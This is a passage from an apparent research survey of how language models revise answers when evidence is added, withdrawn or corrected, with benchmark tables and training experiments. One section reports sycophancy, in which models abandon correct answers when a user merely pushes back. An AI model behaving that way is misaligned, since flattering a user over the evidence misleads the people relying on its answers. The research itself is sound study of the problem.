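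Conversely, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking revised correctly in many cases where it mislabelled the update. It gave the correct answer after 87.3% of defeating updates but labelled only 70.8% of them "weakening", fewer than it did without thinking. A low score on the labels therefore does not show that a model can't use the evidence.

The correct label can be debatable. If an earlier update has already defeated the hypothesis, DeReLab labels further evidence against it as having no effect, because the answer stays the same. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 83.9% of such updates "weakening". This may be a reaction to negative wording, as Sadhu and colleagues suggest, but a second independent defeater does mean that the hypothesis can return only if both defeaters fail.

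### Inheritance and exceptions

In an inheritance conversation, a Kitylu might be a kind of Deraw, a Deraw might be a kind of tool, and tools might have some property. A Kitylu inherits the property from the tool category unless something blocks it. Learning that Deraws lack the property removes the reason to think a Kitylu has it, while learning about another kind of tool should change nothing.

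The model therefore has to work out whether an exception lies on the path to its conclusion, much as Doyle's program follows the justifications that depend on a changed node. On the easier branching hierarchies, GPT-5.1 switched to a wrong answer after 0.9% of irrelevant updates and Gemma-4-31B after 0.3%, compared with 15.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-4-E4B also made few such switches, but it was right after fewer than half of the irrelevant updates because it kept answers that were already wrong.

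*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) presents an earlier test of inheritance from generic statements, such as "birds fly", which allow exceptions. Deveci and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.0% on it. Unlike DeReLab's, its questions are fixed, so it can't provide new ones if models learn the existing ones in training.

### Telling kinds of defeat apart

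DeReLab covers whether an update defeats a conclusion but not how. Deveci and colleagues test the how in ArgGYM, a set of twelve tasks about artificial disputes with 120 problems each. In one task, the model sees a claim that does not stand and must find every point where its support fails, name each defeater and say whether that defeater undermines, undercuts or rebuts.

Some problems also include a failed attempt at reinstatement. In the shipment case, a storeroom log might defeat the claim that the counters searched the wrong storeroom, so the stock count would still be a defeater. The model has to name the log as the reason, so noticing that something attacks the count isn't enough.

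An answer is a complete success only if every part is right. The table gives the complete success rate on this task and four related ones for selected models, all of which reason before answering.

| | Explain why a claim fails | Find which claims stand | Find what an update changes | Make an accepted claim fail | Make an attacked claim stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort | 57.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
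| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 60.8% | 32.5% | 64.2% | 54.2% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 50.8% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 32.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2% | 35.8% | 15.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 20.0% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57.5% on explaining defeat, the average of 100% on problems under the last-link rule and 15% on those under the weakest-link rule. These rules determine which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. The last-link rule compares their final defeasible steps, while the weakest-link rule also includes earlier steps and uncertain premises in the comparison.

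Suppose the manager uses a weak rule to conclude that the part arrived, and a strong rule to conclude from this that the repair can start. A rule of medium strength supports the conclusion that it can't. Under last-link, her argument is stronger than the opposing one because its final rule is strong, but under weakest-link it is weaker because it also relies on the weak rule.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's perfect score under last-link suggests that it can distinguish the three kinds of defeat and recognise a defeater that survives a counterattack. It seems to have difficulty comparing strengths across a whole argument. However, the two sets of problems were generated separately. Nor is weakest-link harder for every model, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.3% under weakest-link and 28.3% under last-link.

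DeReLab leaves open why a model keeps a defeated conclusion. The model may be repeating its earlier answer, or it may be unable to trace what the defeater affects. In ArgGYM's update task, the model receives the dispute and the update together, so it has no earlier answer of its own to repeat. It has to list every claim whose status changes and give the new status. Qwen3.5-27B completed only 15.0% of the problems and GPT-OSS-120B only 5.0%. Tracing the effects of new information can therefore be hard even when a model has no earlier answer to keep.

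Partial scores were much higher. Qwen3.5-27B earned 71.8 out of 100 on the update task, so it often found many of the changes but missed or misjudged at least one. Deveci and colleagues analysed errors in 20 configurations on the task of finding which claims stand. Errors were more common for claims at the end of long derivations in 19 configurations, and for claims that should be left undecided in 16.

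### Constructing a defeater

In the tasks behind the last two columns of the table, the model must change the dispute itself. It can make an accepted claim fail by adding material that defeats the claim's support. It can make an attacked claim stand by defeating the attackers (reinstatement) or by strengthening the support. A program then recomputes which claims stand, so any permitted change that achieves the result counts as correct.

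Most models succeeded more often at making an attacked claim stand than at making an accepted one fail. The two tasks used different problems that were not matched for difficulty, so this may not be another version of the asymmetry. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better when it had to achieve both results in one problem (70.8%) than at either task alone, so differences between the problems clearly affect the scores a great deal.

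A training experiment showed that constructing defeaters and working out their effects are also separate skills. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly when the program confirmed a complete solution. On problems kept out of training, the model's success rate rose from 15.0% to 89.7% at making an accepted claim fail, and from 21.7% to 89.4% at making an attacked claim stand. It rose much less at finding what an update changes (from 1.7% to 13.1%) and at explaining defeat (from 15.8% to 24.4%).

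This was a single training run on one small model, and the training problems included all of these skills. The difference may arise because a model can learn a few reliable ways to defeat a claim, but must check each affected claim to find everything an update changes. The training made no measurable difference on Belief-R or DEFREASING. On defeasible natural language inference, which requires only recognition, accuracy rose by two points, partly because the trained model gave readable answers more often.

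DeFAb, a 2026 benchmark by Cooper and Velasquez, tests the related task of revising a theory to fit an observation, for example by adding an exception to a rule. It generates problems in defeasible abduction, which means finding a hypothesis that would explain the observation. As in ArgGYM, a program checks the solutions exactly and can provide training rewards.

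## Experiments on language models: withdrawing one of several supports

If the courier withdraws its message while the receipt is still on the desk, the manager should still believe that the part arrived. *DeltaLogic* has no removals of this kind, and DeReLab adds defeaters instead of withdrawing premises. Park and colleagues designed their experiment around such removals. They found that language models often make the opposite error to inertia, dropping an answer that the remaining evidence still justifies.

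### The priority task

Each test is a conversation in two stages. The model first answers a question from the initial evidence E₀. A second message then withdraws part of that evidence, R, and repeats the question, so the correct answer depends on E₁ = E₀ \ R. The model's first answer stays in the context even if it was wrong.

In the main task, the model chooses among three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Every problem comes in two versions, which differ only in who has which score.

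| | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A 7, B 9, C 5 | A 9, B 7, C 5 |
| Priority | B | B |
| Correct first answer | B | B |
| Second message | Withdraw "B has priority" | Withdraw "B has priority" |
| Correct second answer | B | A |

The second message is the same in both versions, so the model has to use the scores to determine whether to change its answer. B's score plays a slightly different role from the receipt in the shipment case, because the receipt supports the arrival from the start, whereas the score becomes a reason to choose B only once nobody has priority.

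Park and colleagues gave 2,000 of these questions to ten open-weight models with between four and 32 billion parameters. Nearly every first answer was correct. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same.

The models differ widely, which these averages don't show. The table compares six of the ten models with two simple habits. For the last two columns, the models wrote a brief reason before the second answer, a short form of chain-of-thought.

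| | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: repeat the first answer | 100% | 0% | | |
| Habit: rule out the first answer, take the best of the rest | 0% | 100% | | |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
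| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

OLMo-3-7B almost never kept a correct answer, although guessing among three candidates would have been right a third of the time. But when another candidate had the highest score, the model chose it in 98.9% of cases. It could therefore compare scores, but it seems to have left the first candidate out of the comparison.

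The written reasons show some models doing this. In one problem, S has 837 points, X has 774 and U has 701, and the second message withdraws S's priority. Gemma-3-27B restated the rule correctly but then wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". Park and colleagues describe such errors as cases where a model treats the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the removal of the candidate. In the version where X has 837 points, the same mistake gives the right answer.

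Writing a reason raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same. Where the answer should change, accuracy was almost unchanged at 91.8%. For Gemma-3-4B, however, writing a reason mostly replaced wrongly changing answers with wrongly keeping them. The model kept nearly every answer it should have kept but got fewer than half of the changes right.

Model size only partly explains which models fail. Llama-3.1-8B did far better than Qwen3-14B without reasons. Within the Gemma family, however, accuracy on the answers that should stay rose with size, from 61.7% to 75.2% to 89.3%. Park and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Since Qwen3-32B gets nearly everything right on this task, the leading models of 2026 may well have no trouble with it.

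### Locations, stories and rules

The other three tasks adapt existing collections. In bAbI, the model tracks where people are. If the model reads that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, but withdrawing the second puts her back in the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement is True, False or Unknown, as in the earlier section on deleting premises.

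ProofWriter comes closest to the example of the message and the receipt. Suppose Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. "Anne is quiet" then has two support sets. Park and colleagues withdraw three facts or rules, leaving at least one support set intact when they want the answer to stay the same and breaking every set when they want it to change.

| | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
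|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The models were often wrong on FOLIO and ProofWriter before any support was withdrawn, so some of their wrong answers afterwards may not have replaced correct ones. The fall from the first column to the second gives the minimum share of cases in which the models abandoned a correct answer that was still justified. On average, this minimum is 32% for FOLIO, 24% for ProofWriter, 53% for the priority task and about 12% for bAbI.

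On FOLIO, the models scored higher when withdrawing a premise changed the correct answer than they did on the original questions. The correct answer after every such withdrawal is "Unknown", so the higher scores may only reflect a tendency to answer "Unknown" whenever a premise is removed. Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 97.0% when the answer should change and 12.2% when it should stay the same. The FOLIO scores are also uncertain because the test cases are variants of only 24 original questions. A model that consistently gets the variants of one question wrong loses about four percentage points.

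The pattern reverses on bAbI, where the models did slightly worse when the answer should change. This may reflect inertia, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish keeping the old answer from giving up too much. After Mary's latest report is withdrawn, a model could wrongly keep answering "garden", or it could answer "Unknown", which the prompt allows but which is never correct after a withdrawal in bAbI. The cases where the answer should stay are also easy, since the withdrawn report is either outdated or about somebody else.

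One model can err in different directions depending on the task and on whether it writes a reason, and a single score for "belief revision" would hide this. OLMo-2-7B kept only 0.4% of its justified answers on the priority task. On FOLIO, it was right in 60.2% of the cases where the answer should stay but only 21.2% of those where it should change. When the model wrote a reason, the FOLIO pattern reversed, to 28.2% and 61.8%.

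Reasoning helped on average in every task, but part of the improvement is unrelated to the withdrawal. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so their later answers also benefit from whatever reasoning adds on an ordinary logic problem. On bAbI, the models were more accurate when they reasoned after the withdrawal than they had been before it.

Models can still make mistakes, as a ProofWriter problem about a bald eagle shows. The premises state that the eagle is big, that it is blue, and that if it is big then it is blue. The second message withdraws "the bald eagle is blue" and two rules that don't matter here. The eagle's colour still follows from its size, but all five models whose reasons Park and colleagues printed got the answer wrong. Qwen3-14B wrote that no remaining fact or rule "asserts that the bald eagle is blue". Llama-3.1-8B identified the rule about size but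 concluded that being big "is not enough". Park and colleagues chose this problem because so many models failed it, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

In the logic section's terms, the withdrawn premise still follows from the rest of the belief base, but the models treated an instruction to withdraw it as an instruction to stop believing it.

### Asking the models to reconsider

If the models could reassess the evidence but didn't do so unprompted, telling them to should help. Park and colleagues tested this on five of the smaller models by inserting an instruction between the withdrawal and the repeated question. They used several wordings of each type of instruction. One type told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and keep its answer if that evidence still supported it. Others told it to verify its earlier answer, or to judge independently of it. A control asked only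 for care and accuracy.

The instructions about the remaining evidence worked best, but when the answer should stay the same, they raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average over the four tasks. Their largest gain was 8.6 points, on the priority task, where the general request for accuracy raised accuracy by 7.0 points. Most of that improvement may therefore come from prompting the model to be careful in general. When the answer should change, the instruction to verify the earlier answer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

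An instruction can also move a model's answers in one direction without improving its judgement. In a FOLIO problem, one premise stated that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo, and the conclusion to assess was that they were not. Without an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence, Gemma-3-4B answered "False" both when the message withdrew that premise and when it withdrew an irrelevant one. With the instruction, it answered "Unknown" both times, which corrected the first answer but made the second wrong.

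Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. Before any withdrawal, the models said yes at most 4% of the time on average. They said yes more often after a withdrawal, and on every task except priority the increase was smaller when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. The models may therefore detect some difference between the two cases. But in those tasks, the withdrawals that preserve the answer often concern irrelevant items, which are easy to spot without working out what still follows from the remaining evidence.

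### Blocking attention

A language model produces each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. To study whether the second answer depends more on the evidence or on the first answer, Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the input to the evidence, the first answer, or both. The model produces the start of its reply from that last token.

On the priority cases where the answer should stay the same, nine models averaged 51.3% accuracy with nothing blocked. Blocking the first answer raised this by 0.9 points, and blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. The averages again combine opposite effects, since blocking the first answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22.2 points and lowered Gemma-3-4B's by 17.9. Blocking both segments lowered accuracy by almost 40 points on bAbI but made almost no difference on FOLIO.

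These results cannot show whether a model reassesses the evidence. By the last token, the tokens of the withdrawal message and the repeated question have already attended to the evidence and the first answer, and they can pass that information on. The FOLIO result is therefore equally consistent with a model that doesn't use the premises and one that used them at earlier tokens. The drop on the priority task suggests that the last token draws on the evidence directly, but doesn't show what the model does with that evidence. The blocked and unblocked runs also used different software and separately generated first answers, which may explain some of the difference between them.

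### Fine-tuning on withdrawals

Training had a much larger effect than instructions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on the correct answers after withdrawals. They trained separately for each task and included both kinds of case. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The last two columns show whether training on the priority task alone helps with the others.

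| | Should stay, trained on this task | Should change, trained on this task | Should stay, trained on priority | Should change, trained on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | +44.5 | +9.2 | | |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Within a task, the models learned to keep justified answers without becoming worse, on average, at changing unjustified ones. Reducing one error therefore doesn't have to increase the other in these models. But very little of this learning carried over to other tasks.

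The six-point transfer to FOLIO is even weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from one model. Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 points on answers that should stay, while the other four models gained less than two on average. Gemma-3-4B also lost 12.4 points on answers that should change, so at least part of its gain came from keeping answers more often, whether or not they should stay.

If the models had learned a general procedure, such as setting aside the withdrawn premise and working out what follows from the rest, training on the priority task should have helped more on other tasks. They may instead have learned something specific, such as to include the first candidate when comparing scores. The failure to transfer is not conclusive, however, because a model could learn the general procedure and still get ProofWriter wrong if it can't carry out the inferences. These models had trouble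 with many of the original problems.

### Preserving and updating a list of candidates

Reinforcement learning produced more transfer in a different pair of tasks. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which the model keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence. A program computes the correct list after each turn.

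In the first task, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose there are three candidates: the numbers ascend, their sum is above 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. The model learns that (1, 2, 9) breaks the hidden rule. This triple ascends and its sum is 12, so both of those rules are out and only the third remains. Three kinds of event can follow:

- **Redundant evidence.** The triple (2, 3, 20) also breaks the rule. The list should stay the same, and a wrong list counts as a "failed stay".
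- **A correction.** The earlier record was wrong, and (1, 2, 9) satisfies the rule after all. The first two rules should return and the third should go. A wrong list counts as a "failed update".
- **Irrelevant comments.** Someone says, without evidence, that another rule is certainly right. If the model gets the list right without the comment but wrong with it, this is a "failed isolation".

The second task has the same form, with faults in an electrical circuit as the hypotheses and instrument readings as the evidence.

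Xu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning. The reward was the number of hypotheses in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct list has two hypotheses and the model names only one of them, the reward is 1/2. The training included redundant evidence and corrections but no irrelevant comments. The table gives failure rates for the stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

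| | Rules: failed stay | Rules: failed update | Circuits: failed stay | Circuits: failed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 62.7% |
| Detailed instructions in the prompt | 49.0% | 69.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 12.1% | 15.9% |

The model attempts each case three times and fails the case if any attempt is wrong. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the reported failure rate would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A model that gets the list right on most attempts can therefore have a reported failure rate of 47%.

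Instructing Qwen3.5-9B to restore hypotheses that only the corrected evidence had ruled out did not help. Training reduced both kinds of failure together. The average reduction was 70.9% across both models, both tasks and all three kinds of failure, including tests on the task the model had not trained on. Failed isolation also became rarer. For Qwen3.5-9B trained on the rules task, it fell from 83.7% to 18.6% on that task and from 95.4% to 34.9% on the circuits task.

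This transfer is much better than Park and colleagues found, but the two BeliefTrack tasks are more alike than the priority task and FOLIO, which have little in common apart from the withdrawal. In both BeliefTrack tasks, the model must list the surviving hypotheses and is told explicitly about a correction. A model that learned to check every hypothesis against the current records could do so in either task.

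The untrained Qwen3.5-9B failed more often at updating than at preserving, which seems to contradict the results on the priority task, but the two benchmarks test different events. In BeliefTrack, redundant evidence never changes the correct list, while every correction does. Updating could therefore be harder because the list has to change or because corrections are harder to process. Each correction also supplies new readings or reverses a record, so it combines a withdrawal with new evidence.

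A failed stay also does not always mean that the model dropped something, because the measure counts any wrong list, including one that was wrong before the redundant evidence arrived. But some cases are clear over-retraction. In one transcript, a model had correctly narrowed its list to the rule that the middle number is either the largest or the smallest. It rechecked an earlier triple, (9, −3, −6), and correctly saw that the triple does not fit this rule. The triple was recorded as a "no", so the rule matched the record. The model nevertheless eliminated the rule and returned an empty list.

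The untrained models failed more often as Xu and colleagues increased the number of turns between a mistaken record and its correction. Similarly, participants in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment with coloured balls made better use of a withdrawal when it concerned the latest draw.

### Reducing one error at the cost of the other

A model can give in to unsupported pushback or fail to update on good evidence, and training against only one of these errors can increase the other. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using four open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. After the model answered a question, they sent either a message that named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or a reference note with evidence for the correct answer.

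Giving up a correct answer after the first message resembles over-retraction, since the user hasn't withdrawn anything or offered an argument. Before any training, Qwen3-8B did this in 17.1% of cases on average, and the other three models did so in 50% to 74%. Keeping a wrong answer after the second message resembles inertia.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking collection, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in by 32.9 points, but also cut its rate of correcting itself from a reference note by 53.7 points. Training the same model only to accept evidence on a set of arithmetic problems raised its rate of correcting itself by 15.0 points and its rate of giving in by 11.7 points.

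Training on both kinds of message worked better but not reliably. Llama-3.1-8B improved in both respects on three of the four collections, and Qwen3-8B on only one. Ma and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the neurons and attention heads involved in changing an answer with good reason and those involved in changing it without one. This overlap would make it hard to correct one behaviour without affecting the other.

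Larger models can also make both errors. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, which made them less likely to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour.

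### Reacting to the wording of an update

Over-retraction on the priority task and inertia in DeReLab could both occur because models react to the wording of an update without working out what support remains for their answers. The message "Withdraw 'B has priority'" mentions the model's current answer and withdraws something, so the model would abandon B whatever the scores are. In DeReLab, the update makes the Zibber an exception to the rule about tools but doesn't mention where the Zibber is stored, so the model would keep answering that it is stored indoors.

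The near-zero scores on the priority task fit this explanation well, because the message is identical in both versions and the models with those scores moved away from B in both. The eagle problem also fits, since its message quotes the statement that the model has to judge. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* also supports this explanation with results from a card game, in which Llama-3.1-70B changed its beliefs by a nearly fixed amount, largely regardless of how strong the evidence was.

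The results on bAbI fit this explanation less well. When the answer should stay the same, the message withdraws a report that is outdated or about another person, so it usually gives the model no reason to change its answer. Accuracy still fell by about 12 points. Perhaps the word "withdraw" alone makes some models change their answers. But if any feature of the wording can count as the trigger, the explanation fits almost any result, so it predicts very little.

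Some errors may instead come from failed reasoning. A model that can't find the second derivation of "the eagle is blue" will drop a justified answer, and one that can't trace an exception through a chain of ten rules will keep an unjustified one. This could plausibly explain errors on ProofWriter and on DeReLab's longer chains, but not why Qwen3-14B failed to keep the candidate with the highest of three scores, when it found the highest score every time another candidate had it.

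Changing the wording while keeping the evidence fixed could distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could withdraw B's priority by quoting the original statement, by announcing that priority no longer applies to anyone, or by sending the whole list again without the priority line. The remaining scores and rule would be the same in all three cases. A model that reacts to wording should do much better with some of these messages than with others, while a model that can't do the reasoning should fail equally often with all of them.

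## Measurements of how firmly language models hold a belief

To work out how far to change an estimate after losing a piece of evidence, a reasoner needs to know both the estimate and the belief's weight, which is how much evidence supports it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models track both.

They gave a model a belief about a coin by one of six routes. In four of them the model reads a text:

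- a record that lists every toss in order;
- a summary that states how many heads and tails there were;
- a report from a source that the chance of heads is, say, 75%;
- an instruction to assume a certain chance of heads.

The other two methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. In one, called steering, the researchers add a vector that pushes the model's prediction towards heads or tails. In the other, they copy activations from the end of a long record into a short one.

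A record and its summary contain the same evidence, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. An ideal reasoner would therefore respond to new tosses in the same way after seeing either one. To test whether models do, Li and colleagues showed them 16 new tosses and asked for a new estimate.

### The weight of 64 coin tosses

Li and colleagues measure weight as the number of new tosses that the belief is worth:

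w = m × a / S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new proportion. The table shows the ideal estimates after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones.

| | 4 heads in the new tosses | 12 heads in the new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in the old tosses | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| 48 heads in the old tosses | 64.6% | 74.4% |

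Raising the old proportion from 25% to 75% adds 39.0 points to the estimate, while the same rise in the new proportion adds only 9.8. The old tosses count for four times as much as the 16 new ones, so their weight is 64. If both changes had the same effect on a model's estimate, the model would be treating its 64 old tosses as if there were only 16. Because the weight is a ratio, a model whose estimates shift by only half as much as they should still gets the right score.

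Li and colleagues asked for the estimate both as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses in five of the nine open-weight models they tested.

| | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
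| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses in a record and 9 to 151 in a summary. Larger models were no more accurate. The weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

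Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the question about 100 tosses. Its weight of 100 is therefore an average over many answers that did not use the new tosses and some that did.

A second comparison doesn't depend on the formula. Li and colleagues chose records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model gave the same estimate, to within two points, and then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far after both, but for only one of the two questions. The models' estimates before the added tosses did not reveal these differences.

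The layout of the text also affected how much the 16 new tosses changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome. The prediction moved almost twice as far as it should have when the tosses were on their own line, and didn't move at all when they continued the line of the old record.

### Reading the evidence again

Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without its supporting evidence, and recompute its weight each time from the text they reread. The weight would then depend on the text's form and on the question, as it did in the experiments.

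Writing the counts into the context helped, as it should if this explanation is right. Three of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. They nearly always stated the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they came as a record or as a summary. The models also carried their mistakes into their answers. Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% when the true count gives 42%.

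The steering results support the explanation in two models but are hard to reconcile with it in a third. A steering vector can give a model the prediction that a record of tosses would have produced, without any tosses in the text to support it. After 16 new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of a prediction installed this way, compared with 42% of one based on a real record. The new evidence caused this loss, since a passage of the same length about a town library left the installed prediction in place. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept 34% to 61% of an installed prediction and only 29% of one based on a real record. Most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to the whole text, which may let it store more, but one model of this kind is not enough to tell.

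Li and colleagues came closest to removing evidence when they hid part of a record from Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped every token after the record from attending to the first 48 of its 64 tosses. The weight fell from 14.4 tosses to 4.2, which is the right direction because fewer tosses should count for less. But an ideal reasoner left with 16 tosses would still predict roughly the proportion of heads it could see, whereas the model's prediction followed the record's proportion only a third as closely as before. The model apparently has to attend to the tosses both to make its prediction and to set that prediction's weight.

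The support for the explanation is moderate. Before testing the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller models. Eight of the 14 cases they could evaluate came out as predicted.

The newest models did much better. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as records or as a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol was close for records (67 to 72) but gave summaries only 39 to 49. These are sampled replies, so they don't show whether a model keeps a count or quickly makes one when it needs it.

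### What follows for withdrawals

All of this evidence comes from adding tosses. Li and colleagues never withdraw any, so what their results mean for withdrawal is an inference.

Suppose a model is shown 32 heads in 64 tosses and is then told that eight of the heads came from another coin. Its estimate should fall from 50% to 43%. If it treated its evidence as only 10 heads in 20 tosses and took away eight heads, it would overreact, and its estimate would fall to 21%. If it treated the evidence as worth 151 tosses, it would underreact, and its estimate would fall only to 47%.

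But a model that rereads the text could count the remaining tosses instead of subtracting the withdrawn ones. It would then need no stored weight, only the ability to ignore what was withdrawn. Park and colleagues tested that ability with statements instead of tosses, and their models often dropped answers that the remaining statements still supported. A model that had merely failed to ignore the withdrawn statement would have kept those answers, so rereading can't fully explain the results. One could test the coin case directly by telling a model that 16 tosses in a record came from another coin, and comparing its weight with that of a model that saw only the other 48.

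### How much an earlier answer counts

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much weight models give their own opinion after a tool or a user proposes an answer. They recorded the probabilities that models gave to different answers before and after the proposal. At least on arithmetic problems, the models behaved as if they raised their earlier odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 before updating, whereas Bayes's rule gives those odds full weight, a power of 1.

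For example, suppose a model favours 127 over 137 by 9 to 1 as the answer to 4 × 28 + 15. A calculator then reports 137, which should shift the odds towards 137 by a factor of three. The model should still favour 127 by 3 to 1. But if the model's prior odds are raised to the power of 0.4, they shrink from 9 to 2.4 before the report has any effect, and the model ends up slightly favouring 137.

Checking a wrong proposal didn't necessarily stop the models from adopting it. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models later adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong proposals they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them separately.

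Kumaran and colleagues also found that their models overreacted to opposing advice. When a model could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it would move an ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

Newer models also have trouble when the evidence is messier than coin tosses. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models real results from biology one at a time and asked after each how likely a hypothesis was. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to change their estimates by more than the results justified, and the order of the results affected their final estimates. This study, too, only added evidence and did not test what happens when evidence is removed.

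### Admitting a wrong answer

A model can also have reason to give up an answer without new evidence, because the answer contradicts its existing knowledge. Yang and Jia (2025) studied such cases in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They use "retraction" for a model taking back its own answer, which is different from withdrawing a premise.

A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it can correctly state in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that a model could refute in this way, put each one back into the model's reply, and let the model continue writing. The table shows how often the models retracted the answer.

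| | Name a person with a given profession and birthplace | Name the child of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models did take an answer back, they were usually right to, in 77% to 99% of cases.

Llama-3.1-8B often failed to retract wrong answers partly because it stopped generating too soon. In 74% of the birthplace cases, it ended its sentence straight after the answer. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers in those cases, but adding "is" made no difference on the questions about parents.

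To investigate why models stand by some wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell correct from incorrect answers on unrelated trivia questions. When applied to the models' own answers, the probe predicted poorly which ones were correct but predicted well which ones the model would take back. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe detects what the model believes at that moment, and that models stand by wrong answers because they momentarily believe them.

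*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) supports this reading of such probes. Lu compared correct answers that a model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained to predict correctness often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher.

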